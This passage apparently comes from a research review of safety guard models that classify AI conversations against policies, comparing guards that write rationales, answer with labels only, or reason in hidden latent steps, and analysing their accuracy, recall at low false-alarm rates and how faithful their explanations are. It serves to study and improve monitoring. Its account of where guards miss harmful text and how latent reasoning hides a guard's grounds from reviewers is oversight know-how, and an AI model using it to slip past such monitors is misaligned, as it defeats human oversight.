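| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 59.00 | 51.57 |
| AdaGuard-0.6B, supervised only | 81.70 | 51.01 |
| AdaGuard-4B, supervised only | 89.90 | 72.56 |
| AdaGuard-8B, after SafePO | 89.50 | 76.80 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.10 | 80.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10 | 83.06 |

The 4B guard gained 21 points on DynaBench, about two thirds of its gain on AdaptiveSafety. This is good evidence that it learned something general about applying rules, although the change of format also contributes to both gains.

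The smallest guard scored almost 82% on AdaptiveSafety but 51% on DynaBench, the same score as calling every conversation compliant. A guard can evidently do well on AdaptiveSafety by learning patterns that are of no use with another team's policies, so it is risky to rely on AdaptiveSafety alone.

DynaGuard-8B scores 3.3 points higher than AdaGuard-8B on DynaBench, so training on counterfactual data has not beaten DynaGuard's method on the kind of conversation DynaGuard was trained on. But AdaGuard seems to generalize better to unfamiliar data. It trailed GPT-5.2 by 6 points of accuracy on DynaBench, while DynaGuard trailed GPT-5.2 by 12 on AdaptiveSafety. The AdaptiveSafety result isn't entirely fair to DynaGuard, which was trained on chatbot conversations and may have had trouble with long records of tool calls rather than with the policies. AdaGuard also used about 11,000 supervised examples,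 compared with DynaGuard's 80,000.

Feng and colleagues don't report how often AdaGuard judges both versions of a counterfactual pair correctly. They could calculate this from their existing test set if it keeps the pairs together. The rule-removal test would be harder, because AdaGuard's policy counterfactuals mostly modify rules rather than delete them. If counterfactual training works as intended, AdaGuard's flip rate should be well above DynaGuard's 36%.

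## Whether the written reasoning improves the verdict

In GuardReasoner's ablation, R-SFT scores 6 to 16 points higher than label-only training on the same four datasets, but the label-only guards look suspiciously weak. A fairer test is to train two guards from the same base model on the same examples, removing only the rationales from one guard's training data. Dongbin Na ran this test on harm detection, and the NVIDIA team ran it on both harm detection and custom policies.

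### LeanGuard

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na used GuardReasoner's own training data. One guard learned to write the rationale and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. Both saw about 127,000 examples once, with the same optimizer and schedule. Na trained every version three times with different random seeds and scored it by GuardReasoner's three-task average F1:

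| Base model | Parameters | With rationales | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, the rationales made no measurable difference. With three runs of each version and standard deviations of at most 0.4, a benefit of up to about 0.8 points is still possible, but not one close to the 6.3 points in GuardReasoner's ablation at this model size. T5 did much worse with rationales, but Na gives that result little weight because this kind of model may make more mistakes when it has to continue from its own imperfect text.

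Na also tested the released GuardReasoner-1B, which scored 82.05, 0.63 points more than the label-only Llama guard. GuardReasoner-1B was trained with three passes through the data plus HS-DPO, while the label-only guard had one pass, so the extra training could explain the difference. A longer training schedule raised the ModernBERT guard's score by about half a point without any rationales.

The paper concludes that the finding also applies to models with 3 billion parameters, but its controlled comparison only goes up to 1.24 billion. At the larger size, Na only compares GuardReasoner-3B's published score of 82.50 with the ModernBERT guard's score, and the two models differ in much more than their rationales.

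LeanGuard, the ModernBERT guard, reads the whole text in a single pass, outputs three labels and can't write a rationale. Na claims only that such a guard is sufficient for these tests, since ModernBERT is newer than Llama 3.2 and this may have helped. Other label-only guards support the claim. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on the same three tasks. It averaged 82.8 or 84.5, depending on how they mapped its labels to safe and unsafe, compared with 84.0 for GuardReasoner-8B.

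Na's estimate that LeanGuard uses about 100 times less computation than a reasoning guard assumes that the reasoning guard processes the entire text again for every token it writes. Language models normally avoid this by storing their intermediate results. Liu and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds per query for their label-only 1B guard and 27 for GuardReasoner-1B, a factor of about three.

Na also reports that LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.0 to 80.6 when Na randomly corrupted 30% of its training labels. However, Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the same corrupted labels, so the experiment can't show which kind of guard is more robust to wrong labels.

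### Two label-only baselines seven points apart

Liu et al. and Na both trained Llama-3.2-1B on labels from the same four sources, yet one reports an F1 of 74.71 and the other 81.42. The lower score is given as the average of three task scores, but those scores (70.74 for prompts, 77.99 for responses and 68.10 for refusals) average 72.28, so at least one of the four numbers must be wrong.

If the task scores are right, most of the mixed baseline's shortfall against R-SFT comes from refusals. The same model trained only on WildGuard's labels scored 87.96 on refusals. If the mixed baseline had matched that score, its average would have been 78.9, about two points below R-SFT.

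The two teams' training also differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues give their settings for R-SFT and don't list separate ones for the baselines, so the first column assumes they used the same settings for both:

| | Liu and colleagues | Na |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Original datasets | GuardReasonerTrain |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 1 |
| Batch size | 384 | 16 |
| Weight updates (approx.) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
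| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Weights trained | All | Apparently a small added set (LoRA) |
| Runs | One reported | 3 |

The source of the labels seems to be the most likely explanation. According to Na, every example in GuardReasonerTrain has a verdict on all three questions. The original datasets may not have had consistent refusal labels, so a guard trained on them directly could have learned to detect refusals poorly. This would fit the sharp drop in refusal detection when Liu and colleagues added three datasets to WildGuard. If so, R-SFT benefited from better labels as well as from rationales.

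The label-only guard might also have memorised mistakes in the labels over three passes through the training data, though this is less convincing because LeanGuard improved with longer training. The amount of training is also an unlikely explanation, because Na's guard took eight times as many steps, each about a fifth as large.

Retraining the baseline that scored 74.71 on the verdicts in GuardReasonerTrain, with everything else unchanged, would show how much the labels matter. Until someone does this, Na's comparison is better evidence on whether rationales help, because both of its guards learned from the same labels.

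### NVIDIA's comparison on custom policies

Sreedhar and colleagues compared label-only and reasoning guards trained on WildGuardMix, using two base models. The last column gives the standard deviation when the Llama reasoning guard answered the same test four times:

| Base model | Test | Labels only | With rationales | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Harm detection | 0.832 | 0.841 | +0.009 | 0.002 |
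| Llama 8B | DynaGuardrail | 0.871 | 0.876 | +0.005 | 0.006 |
| Llama 8B | CoSApien | 0.818 | 0.882 | +0.064 | 0.020 |
| Llama 8B | Custom-policy average | 0.845 | 0.878 | +0.033 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Harm detection | 0.807 | 0.830 | +0.023 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | DynaGuardrail | 0.844 | 0.830 | −0.014 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | CoSApien | 0.818 | 0.837 | +0.019 | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | Custom-policy average | 0.831 | 0.834 | +0.003 | – |

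The Llama guard's gain on CoSApien is the largest in the table and about three times the usual variation between repeated answers. One would expect reasoning to matter there, since CoSApien's policies can contradict the harm categories in the training data. Label-only training didn't improve the Llama model's CoSApien score, which was already 0.822 before any fine-tuning.

The gain came from four of the five policies. F1 rose from 0.720 to 0.865 for the game developer, from 0.850 to 0.947 for a book publisher, and by smaller amounts for a prosecutor's office and a film company. On the fifth policy, for language learning, both guards scored near 0.98. Gemma's scores rose on the same four policies, by at most 0.063.

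Still, the gap between the two Llama guards amounts to perhaps ten verdicts out of only 200 prompts. Gemma's gain on CoSApien is within the normal spread, and a loss on DynaGuardrail nearly cancels that gain in the average. These results suggest that rationales help a guard trained on one taxonomy adapt to unusual policies, but the evidence comes mostly from one pair of Llama guards.

#### A gain that may come from the threshold

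The Llama guard's harm-detection gain of 0.009 is an average over nine tests, and two of them account for all of it. F1 rose by 0.069 on the OpenAI Moderation set and by 0.059 on XSTest. On the other seven tests, the label-only guard scored 0.007 higher on average. OpenAI Moderation also accounted for about half of Gemma's gain.

On these two sets, the rationales may have reduced false alarms rather than helped catch disguised attacks. Sreedhar and colleagues describe both sets as harder and adversarial, but Liu and colleagues list both as having no adversarial prompts, and XSTest tests for exaggerated caution.

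In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner's data and tested it with and without written reasoning. They seem to have trained a single model on rationales and made it answer immediately for the test without reasoning, so in that test it is not a label-only guard like Na's.

With reasoning, the model's accuracy over nine harm-detection sets rose from 76.9% to 80.6%, but its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.884 to 0.855. That area is the chance that a random harmful text gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a text unsafe. The model therefore ranked texts by risk better without reasoning, even though it gave more wrong verdicts at the default threshold.

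The contrast is clearest on OpenAI Moderation, where reasoning raised accuracy from 67% to 81% but lowered the area under the curve from 0.950 to 0.921. A developer could probably have gained much of that accuracy without reasoning by raising the threshold. The same may be true of NVIDIA's guards, but their F1 scores alone aren't enough to tell.

### Does the guard decide before it writes?

Na argues that rationales don't improve the verdict because the guard has already made its decision. Part of the argument concerns information. The guard generates the rationale *R* from the text *X*, so once *X* is known, *R* can't reveal anything more about the correct label *Y*:

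I(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0

This is true but, as Na acknowledges, it does little to settle whether written reasoning improves the verdict. Writing out a long multiplication also adds no information to the two numbers, yet it makes the answer easier to find. Na therefore turned to two experiments.

In one experiment, a reasoning guard wrote several rationales for each text, and Na took a majority vote over the verdicts. This changed the verdict on 5.08% of texts.

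Na used a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a model's internal state. Na trained it to recognise the guard's verdict from the state just before the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the rationale. The probe's average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both an early token and the last one.

#### What resampling cannot show

In the resampling experiment, the guard writes a rationale before every verdict. The agreement between verdicts shows that which rationale it writes matters little, but it might still need to write one. Similarly, someone who multiplies 17 by 24 on paper ten times should get 408 every time, but that doesn't mean they knew the answer beforehand.

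Changing 5% of verdicts would also be enough to matter. Suppose a guard's immediate verdict is wrong on 15% of texts, and reasoning changes 5% of all verdicts. If every change is a correction, reasoning removes a third of the errors and raises accuracy from 85% to 90%.

Na's formula doesn't account for this possibility. It gives a minimum remaining error rate of (1 − ε) times the original rate, where ε is the share of verdicts that change. In this example, the minimum is 14.25%. This minimum would hold if changes were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Without that assumption, the lowest possible error rate is the original rate minus ε, which is 10%.

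Chegini and colleagues compared the verdicts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave immediately with those it gave after reasoning. Without reasoning, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors but caused 63 new false alarms, so the model's verdicts weren't fixed before it reasoned.

Changing a verdict doesn't always improve it. The researchers present these counts as an example of reasoning raising accuracy, but they don't specify whether the model was fine-tuned. The version without fine-tuning was 77.7% accurate when it reasoned and 80.0% when it didn't. If the counts come from that version and cover the same tests, reasoning removed 642 false alarms overall but made the model miss an even larger number of harmful texts.

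#### What the probe cannot show

The guard has read the whole text before it starts its rationale. A probe may then detect that the text concerns weapons or drugs, which predicts the verdict well on most harm-detection tests. Detecting the topic early doesn't establish that the guard has finished deciding. For the hunting outfitter's chatbot, a probe would detect the mention of a rifle cartridge just as easily at the first token of the rationale, but the verdict depends on whether the season is open.

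The average could also stay flat while individual cases change. For example, confidence could rise from 0.5 to 0.8 on some texts and fall by the same amount on an equal number of others. Na does not report how often the early and late readings disagree on the same text.

Na adds that a single linear direction in LeanGuard's internal state separates harmful from harmless texts well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.926. But LeanGuard's final layer is linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable. The result is therefore stronger evidence that LeanGuard has learned the task than that the task is simple.

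Chegini and colleagues tracked confidence more directly by stopping the rationale after each token and asking for the verdict. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. The average probability also rose steadily across false alarms. This suggests that reasoning can lead a model to a wrong verdict, but the averages overstate how often this happens because they include only harmless texts that the model ended up flagging. They leave out harmless texts that the model leaned toward flagging until reasoning corrected it, for which the probability would fall.

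### Recall when false alarms must be rare

A service that checks millions of harmless messages needs a guard that rarely blocks them. Its developers may choose a threshold at which the guard flags at most 1% of harmless texts, then measure recall at that threshold. Setting the threshold requires a score, usually the probability the guard assigns to the "unsafe" label.

Na and Chegini and colleagues both found that reasoning guards do badly on this measure:

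| Comparison | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Na: LeanGuard against a reasoning guard | 44.8% | 10.1% |
| Chegini and colleagues: Llama 8B in two modes | 40.0% | 13.8% |

The figures are very similar, but the second comparison is better evidence about reasoning because Chegini and colleagues changed only whether the model reasoned. LeanGuard differs from Na's reasoning guard in architecture and size. Chegini and colleagues also found the same pattern in every general-purpose model they tested on harm detection, though the gap was smaller in some.

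Given 10,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, the fine-tuned Llama model with reasoning would catch 77 of the harmful messages at its default threshold but wrongly flag about 1,530 harmless ones. If false alarms were limited to 100, it would catch 14 harmful messages, while the same model without reasoning would catch 40.

A rationale usually ends with a clear conclusion. Once the guard has written that a message is harmful, it gives "unsafe" a probability close to 1, even if it could easily have argued the other way. Confident mistakes then get the same scores as correct verdicts, so raising the threshold can't separate them. At this limit, the fine-tuned model's recall on XSTest was 0% with reasoning and 78% without it.

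The usual score may therefore be the wrong one for a reasoning guard. The probability that a text is unsafe should take account of all the rationales the guard might have written:

P(unsafe | *x*) = Σ_r P(*r* | *x*) × P(unsafe | *x*, *r*)

Both studies compute the score from a single rationale, so it measures only P(unsafe | *x*, *r*). If 7 out of 10 sampled rationales lead to "unsafe", a score of 0.7 would describe the guard's uncertainty much better than the 0.99 it might give after any one of those seven. Neither study measures recall with scores averaged over several rationales. Averaging would take several times as much compute, and it would help little if the guard's rationales nearly always reach the same verdict.

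Chegini and colleagues tried three other remedies:

- **Asking the model how sure it is**, on a scale from 0 to 100, didn't help. For QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, recall was 15.5% with this score and 16.8% with the ordinary one.
- **Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain** raised QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%. Across the tests, reasoning still did worse than answering directly.
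- **Averaging the scores from both modes** recovered most of the lost recall on harm detection, and sometimes slightly more. A developer then has to pay for both modes on every message.

For a guard that blocks messages automatically, these results are a stronger argument against written reasoning than the small differences in F1. They matter less if the guard only selects cases for human review, where more false alarms may be acceptable. All of these results come from tests that use a fixed definition of harm.

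### Where reasoning is more likely to help

Na's conclusion is limited to short labelling tasks like this. Na predicts that rationales should help when a verdict takes several steps, as when a rule combines conditions or requires the guard to look something up. Na doesn't test this prediction, but some of Apple's other results support it.

Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, in which a model checks whether a document supports an answer. This resembles applying a custom policy, since the correct verdict depends on a second text that changes from case to case. The table shows QwQ-32B's accuracy without any fine-tuning:

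| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm detection, average of nine sets | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| Hallucination detection, average of six sets | 81.4% | 85.8% |
| FinanceBench (financial questions) | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 89.6% | 83.7% |

The same model gained almost nothing from reasoning on harm detection but more than 25 points on the two sets that most often require calculation. Its ranking also improved on hallucination detection, where the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.889 to 0.921, but got slightly worse on harm detection. The PubMedQA results show that reasoning doesn't always help when there is a document to check. But working out whether a purchase was within 60 days, or whether an exception in rule 12 cancels rule 3, seems closer to what FinanceBench tests than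 to what ToxicChat does.

Tests with policies also hint that written reasoning helps. Besides NVIDIA's gain on CoSApien, Qwen3-4B detected the removal of a rule 82% of the time with thinking on and 64% with it off. But neither result comes from comparing guards trained on varied policies with and without rationales.

Rationales can be useful even when they don't change the verdict. If a guard cites rule 3, a reviewer can check whether rule 3 applies instead of searching the whole policy. Na accepts this benefit but suggests generating an explanation only when someone asks for one. An explanation written later would be enough to check the verdict against the policy, but it wouldn't tell the reviewer why the guard reached that verdict. If Na is right that guards decide before writing their reasoning, a rationale written before the verdict wouldn't either.

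### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment is Na's comparison on data where the policy varies. Researchers could train two guards from the same base model on the same data, which would cover thousands of policies and include policy counterfactuals. Both guards would have to list the broken rules, but only one would write a rationale first. Each should be trained several times at its own best learning rate, so that a weak baseline doesn't skew the result.

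A third guard that writes meaningless filler before its verdict, using as many tokens as the reasoning guard, would help explain any gain. If it did as well as the reasoning guard, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from the content of the reasoning.

The most useful test would group items by how many steps the verdict requires, from a single rule to rules with exceptions that depend on other rules. It should also count how often each guard gets both versions of a counterfactual pair right. If Na's prediction is correct, the two main guards should score about the same on single rules, and the reasoning guard should score higher when rules interact. If the label-only guard does as well even on the hardest policies, developers would have little reason to make a guard write out its reasoning before its verdict, except to let reviewers read it.

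## Training with rationales but answering without them

A guard model can learn from rationales without having to write one for every message it classifies. A rationale provides far more text to learn from than a label does, and it can identify the details that decide the case. If training on rationales changes how the model processes a message, some of the benefit could remain when it gives a verdict without writing a rationale first.

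The main reason to leave out rationales when answering is speed. Sreedhar and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds per item for a guard that writes no rationale and about 0.051 seconds for one that writes full rationales. They ran many items at once on eight GPUs, which hides much of the delay for a single item. GuardReasoner-8B took about 4 seconds per item when the *LPG* team ran items one at a time, and 0.8 seconds when Liu, Li and colleagues ran them in batches of eight. Reported speed-ups therefore depend heavily on the test setup.

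### One guard with two modes

Sreedhar and colleagues trained a guard to work both ways. They randomly chose half of the WildGuardMix examples to keep their rationales and gave the other half only labels. A special token at the start of each prompt marks which kind of answer the guard should give, so a developer can choose for each message. These are the F1 scores for the Llama guards:

| Training | Writes a rationale in use | Harm detection | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | Custom-policy average |
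|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Two modes | No | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Two modes | Yes | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| Rationales only | Yes | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |

On harm detection, the two-mode guard did as well without writing a rationale as with one, and scored 0.015 higher than the label-only guard. Almost 90% of that gain came from two of the nine tests, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. The same two tests accounted for the gain from written rationales in NVIDIA's main comparison, possibly because the guard raised fewer false alarms. The two-mode guard seems to retain whatever it learned about these texts from the rationales, even when it answers without writing one.

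Answering without a rationale worked less well on CoSApien. Writing out the reasoning raised the Llama guard's F1 there by 0.033 and a Gemma guard's by 0.045. Without written reasoning, the two-mode Gemma guard scored 0.797, lower than the 0.818 of its label-only counterpart. CoSApien is small, but the results for both models suggest that a guard has to write its reasoning to benefit much on unusual policies.

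The researchers recommend the fast mode when the taxonomy is the same as in training, and the writing mode when it changes. This advice is reasonable for Llama, but for Gemma the writing mode lowered F1 on DynaGuardrail by almost as much as it raised it on CoSApien, and the custom-policy averages were nearly equal (0.831 and 0.835).

### DT-Guard's mixed training

In use, DT-Guard outputs three labels without a rationale: the intent (normal, risky or attack), the risk category and the safety level, in that order. Because the intent comes before the verdict, the labels work a little like a very short rationale. Adding intent labels to a guard trained without rationales raised average F1 from 85.1 to 85.6.

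Liu, Miao and colleagues then varied which training examples had rationales. Every version answered with labels alone:

| Examples with rationales in training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| All | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Random half | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| All borderline cases, half of the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |

Training on rationales for every example lowered DT-Guard's F1 by 2.8 points, probably because the guard never practised giving labels directly. Including rationales for a random half of the examples also lowered the score, which is more surprising because the same split helped NVIDIA's guard. One possible reason is that NVIDIA used a token to distinguish examples with rationales from those without, while the DT-Guard paper describes no such marker. This is only a guess, since the base models and data also differ.

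The best mixture scored only 0.4 points higher than training without rationales, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Scores on individual tests changed much more. F1 rose from 87.4 to 93.6 on XSTest and from 66.5 to 72.3 on ToxicChat, but fell from 79.8 to 70.2 on Sorry-Bench. The guard seems to have become more lenient, so as with NVIDIA's guard, rationales may have mainly changed how readily it flags a text.

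### How LPG replaces written reasoning

At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. It uses the hidden state to choose the next token, which becomes the input for the next step. In latent reasoning, the model skips choosing a token and uses the hidden state itself to form the next input. One latent step can carry more information than a word, but people can't read it.

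LPG starts from a template for written reasoning with one part on the user's intent and another on the relevant rules. It replaces the intent part with four latent steps and the policy part with six, then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 2". A small network, Proj, turns each hidden state *h* into the next input *e*:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Proj(*h*ₜ)

Labels alone give the guard little indication of what these steps should contain, so the training loss has four terms:

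L = 2 L_verdict + 10 L_match + L_written + 0.5 L_summary

- **L_verdict** is the usual loss on the text of the verdict.
- **L_match** penalises differences between the guard's hidden states and a teacher's at the point where the verdict begins. A much smaller part of this term does the same at the end of each reasoning part.
- **L_written** trains the model on the full written reasoning, so that it keeps this ability.
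- **L_summary** trains the model to reconstruct a short summary of each part from its latent steps.

The main part of L_match averages over the *N* layers of the network:

(1/*N*) Σₗ SmoothL1(*h*ₗ guard, *h*ₗ teacher) / sd(*h*ₗ teacher)

SmoothL1 measures the distance between two states while limiting the influence of very large differences. Dividing by the standard deviation, sd, puts the layers on a similar scale.

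In the hunting example, the intent steps should hold enough information to reconstruct "The user wants a cartridge for a deer hunt after the season has closed", and the policy steps enough to reconstruct "Rule 2 forbids help with hunting out of season". Qwen3-32B writes the reasoning and the summaries, but a different teacher provides the hidden states. In the paper's pseudocode, that teacher is the guard itself, reading the full written reasoning. L_match therefore trains the guard to reach the same hidden state after ten latent steps as it would after reading that reasoning.

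### What LPG's latent steps add

LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy, with 96.9% on GuardSet-X and 72.2% on the modified DynaBench test with shuffled and removed rules. Its training data includes examples from both GuardSet-X and DynaBench. It took 748 milliseconds per item, about one-eleventh as long as Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a general model that writes at great length, so it makes the speed-up look large. Versions of LPG with different kinds of reasoning make a fairer comparison. These are their results on the modified DynaBench test:

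| Reasoning before the verdict | Accuracy | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | – |
| 10 latent steps | 72.2% | 871 ms |
| More latent steps | 73.5% | 1,344 ms |
| Written | 73.1% | About 4,200 ms |

This is the closest anyone has come to comparing guards trained on varied policies with and without reasoning. Written reasoning added 5 points, and ten latent steps, which produce no text, added about 4 in roughly a fifth of the time. Most of the benefit on this test therefore seems to come from the extra computation before the verdict.

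The 4-point difference calls for caution. It amounts to only about 22 verdicts if the modified test has as many items as DynaBench, and the team tested the guard more than once but trained it only once. The paper also doesn't specify which loss terms the version without reasoning kept. If that version was trained only on verdicts, the other versions' training on rationales could explain some of the difference.

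Removing the main part of L_match lowered accuracy on GuardSet-X by nearly 20 points, to about 77%. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 75.6%, so verdict labels and summaries were evidently not enough to make the latent steps useful. The drop may overstate how much rationales help, since removing the latent steps altogether lowered the score on the modified DynaBench test by only 4 points. Latent steps without this guidance may therefore be worse than none, but the paper doesn't report both ablations on the same test.

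### CoLaGuard's gradual compression

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) removes the written reasoning gradually. Its guard, CoLaGuard, first learns to write the rationales from GuardReasoner's training data. The next stage replaces the first written step with a latent step, the stage after that replaces the first two, and so on up to six. About 80% of the examples have six steps or fewer. A final stage deletes any written steps that remain.

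Unlike LPG, CoLaGuard has no target for its latent steps. The loss covers only the remaining text and the labels, so the latent steps have to become useful for predicting them. To make the hidden state *h* more like the word inputs that the model is used to, the team mixes it with *w*, a weighted average of the inputs for likely next words:

*e* = α*h* + (1 − α)*w*

They lower α from 1 to 0.6 during training. The 8B model then passes the mixture through a small trainable network.

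CoLaGuard-8B matched GuardReasoner-8B on ten harm-detection tests, with an average F1 of 83.78 against 83.77, and was 12.9 times faster. Without the mixing, a guard with six latent steps scored 81.82. Sai and colleagues also cut the number of latent steps when the finished guard was in use:

| Latent steps in use | Average F1 | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 ms |
| 2 | 82.31 | 256 ms |
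| 4 | 82.43 | 294 ms |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 ms |

The guard does use its latent steps, but the gap of 2.9 points probably overstates what they add. The team trained it to answer after six steps and didn't retrain it to answer after none. They also didn't train a label-only guard on the same data. Their baseline without reasoning, Llama Guard 3, scored 75.55 but was trained differently.

### A fairer test of latent steps

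Liu, Li and colleagues provide better controls. They started from the released GuardReasoner models, which had already learned from rationales, and continued training in different ways. The scores are average F1 over harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
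| Latent steps (REALGUARD) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

After further training on labels, the guards answered without rationales and still scored within 1 point of the original GuardReasoner, so most of their ability to detect harm evidently doesn't depend on writing rationales. Latent steps added 1.2 to 2.1 points over label-only training, and between 45% and 73% of that gain came from refusal detection. The 8B REALGUARD used only 1.6 latent steps per item on average, which leaves little room for long latent reasoning.

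All of these guards learned from rationales at some point, so the controls can't show whether rationales were necessary. LeanGuard, which never trained on rationales, averages 82.9, the same as REALGUARD-1B's average over three training runs.

### Whether the gains survive on unseen policies

The DT-Guard, CoLaGuard and REALGUARD papers report no tests with custom policies. Liu, Li and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated changing safety policies.

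LPG has the most relevant test. PolicyGuardBench consists of records of AI agents using websites, each paired with a rule, and LPG did not train on it. These are the F1 scores:

| Guard | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 |
| LPG-4B | 77.9 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 77.6 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.5 |

LPG was 16 points more accurate than DynaGuard-4B on GuardSet-X, but its lead in F1 on PolicyGuardBench was less than 1 point. Much of its advantage on GuardSet-X may therefore come from familiarity with that dataset. The PolicyGuardBench result is also hard to interpret, because GuardReasoner-8B did almost as well despite its very low score on DynaBench. The paper gives no accuracy or false-alarm rate for PolicyGuardBench, so a guard that flags too much could still score well.

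LPG did better than DynaGuard-4B on two unseen harm-detection sets, with an F1 of 96.4 against 86.3 on HarmBench and 84.1 against 81.1 on WildGuardTest. But the policy for each harmful text includes the category that the text violates, which allows the same shortcut as LPG's training lists. A more informative test would compare the versions with no reasoning, with latent steps and with written reasoning on policies from a dataset that none of them trained on.

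### What a reviewer loses

LPG still gives the number of the broken rule. But if it outputs "unsafe, policy 2" for the hunting question, a reviewer can't tell whether the verdict depended on the closed season or on the mention of a cartridge. DT-Guard gives an intent and a category, while CoLaGuard gives only its verdicts. Sai and colleagues warn that latent reasoning may make biases from the training rationales harder to detect.

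If a guard model can answer with or without writing a rationale, a developer can run it again and have it write one when someone asks for an explanation, though the second run may reach a different verdict.

REALGUARD has a separate model that writes explanations on request, using the conversation and the guard's latent states. A language model judged 87.7% of its explanations for the 8B guard acceptable, and people agreed with the judge's acceptability ratings about 95% of the time on a sample. The acceptance rate was 83.8% for a version that saw only the conversation and 59.0% for one that saw only the latent states. Plausibility therefore depends mostly on the conversation, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what the guard did. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations need not be faithful, and they show a fluent one that defends a wrong verdict.

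*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* goes further in recovering the reasoning. Its guard, LR-Guard, learns from the "safe" and "unsafe" cases written by a teacher model, ARBITER, and can reconstruct them from its internal states. In 100 examples checked by one annotator, the reconstruction preserved the meaning of all three parts of ARBITER's reasoning in 72, and its conclusion agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85. ARBITER's written comparison matched its own verdict about as often, so LR-Guard may have learned some of the disagreement from ARBITER.

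The same team replaced LR-Guard's latent states with those from another message. When the other message had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct verdict. This is good evidence that the latent states influence the verdict, but it doesn't establish that the reconstructed text describes how they do so.
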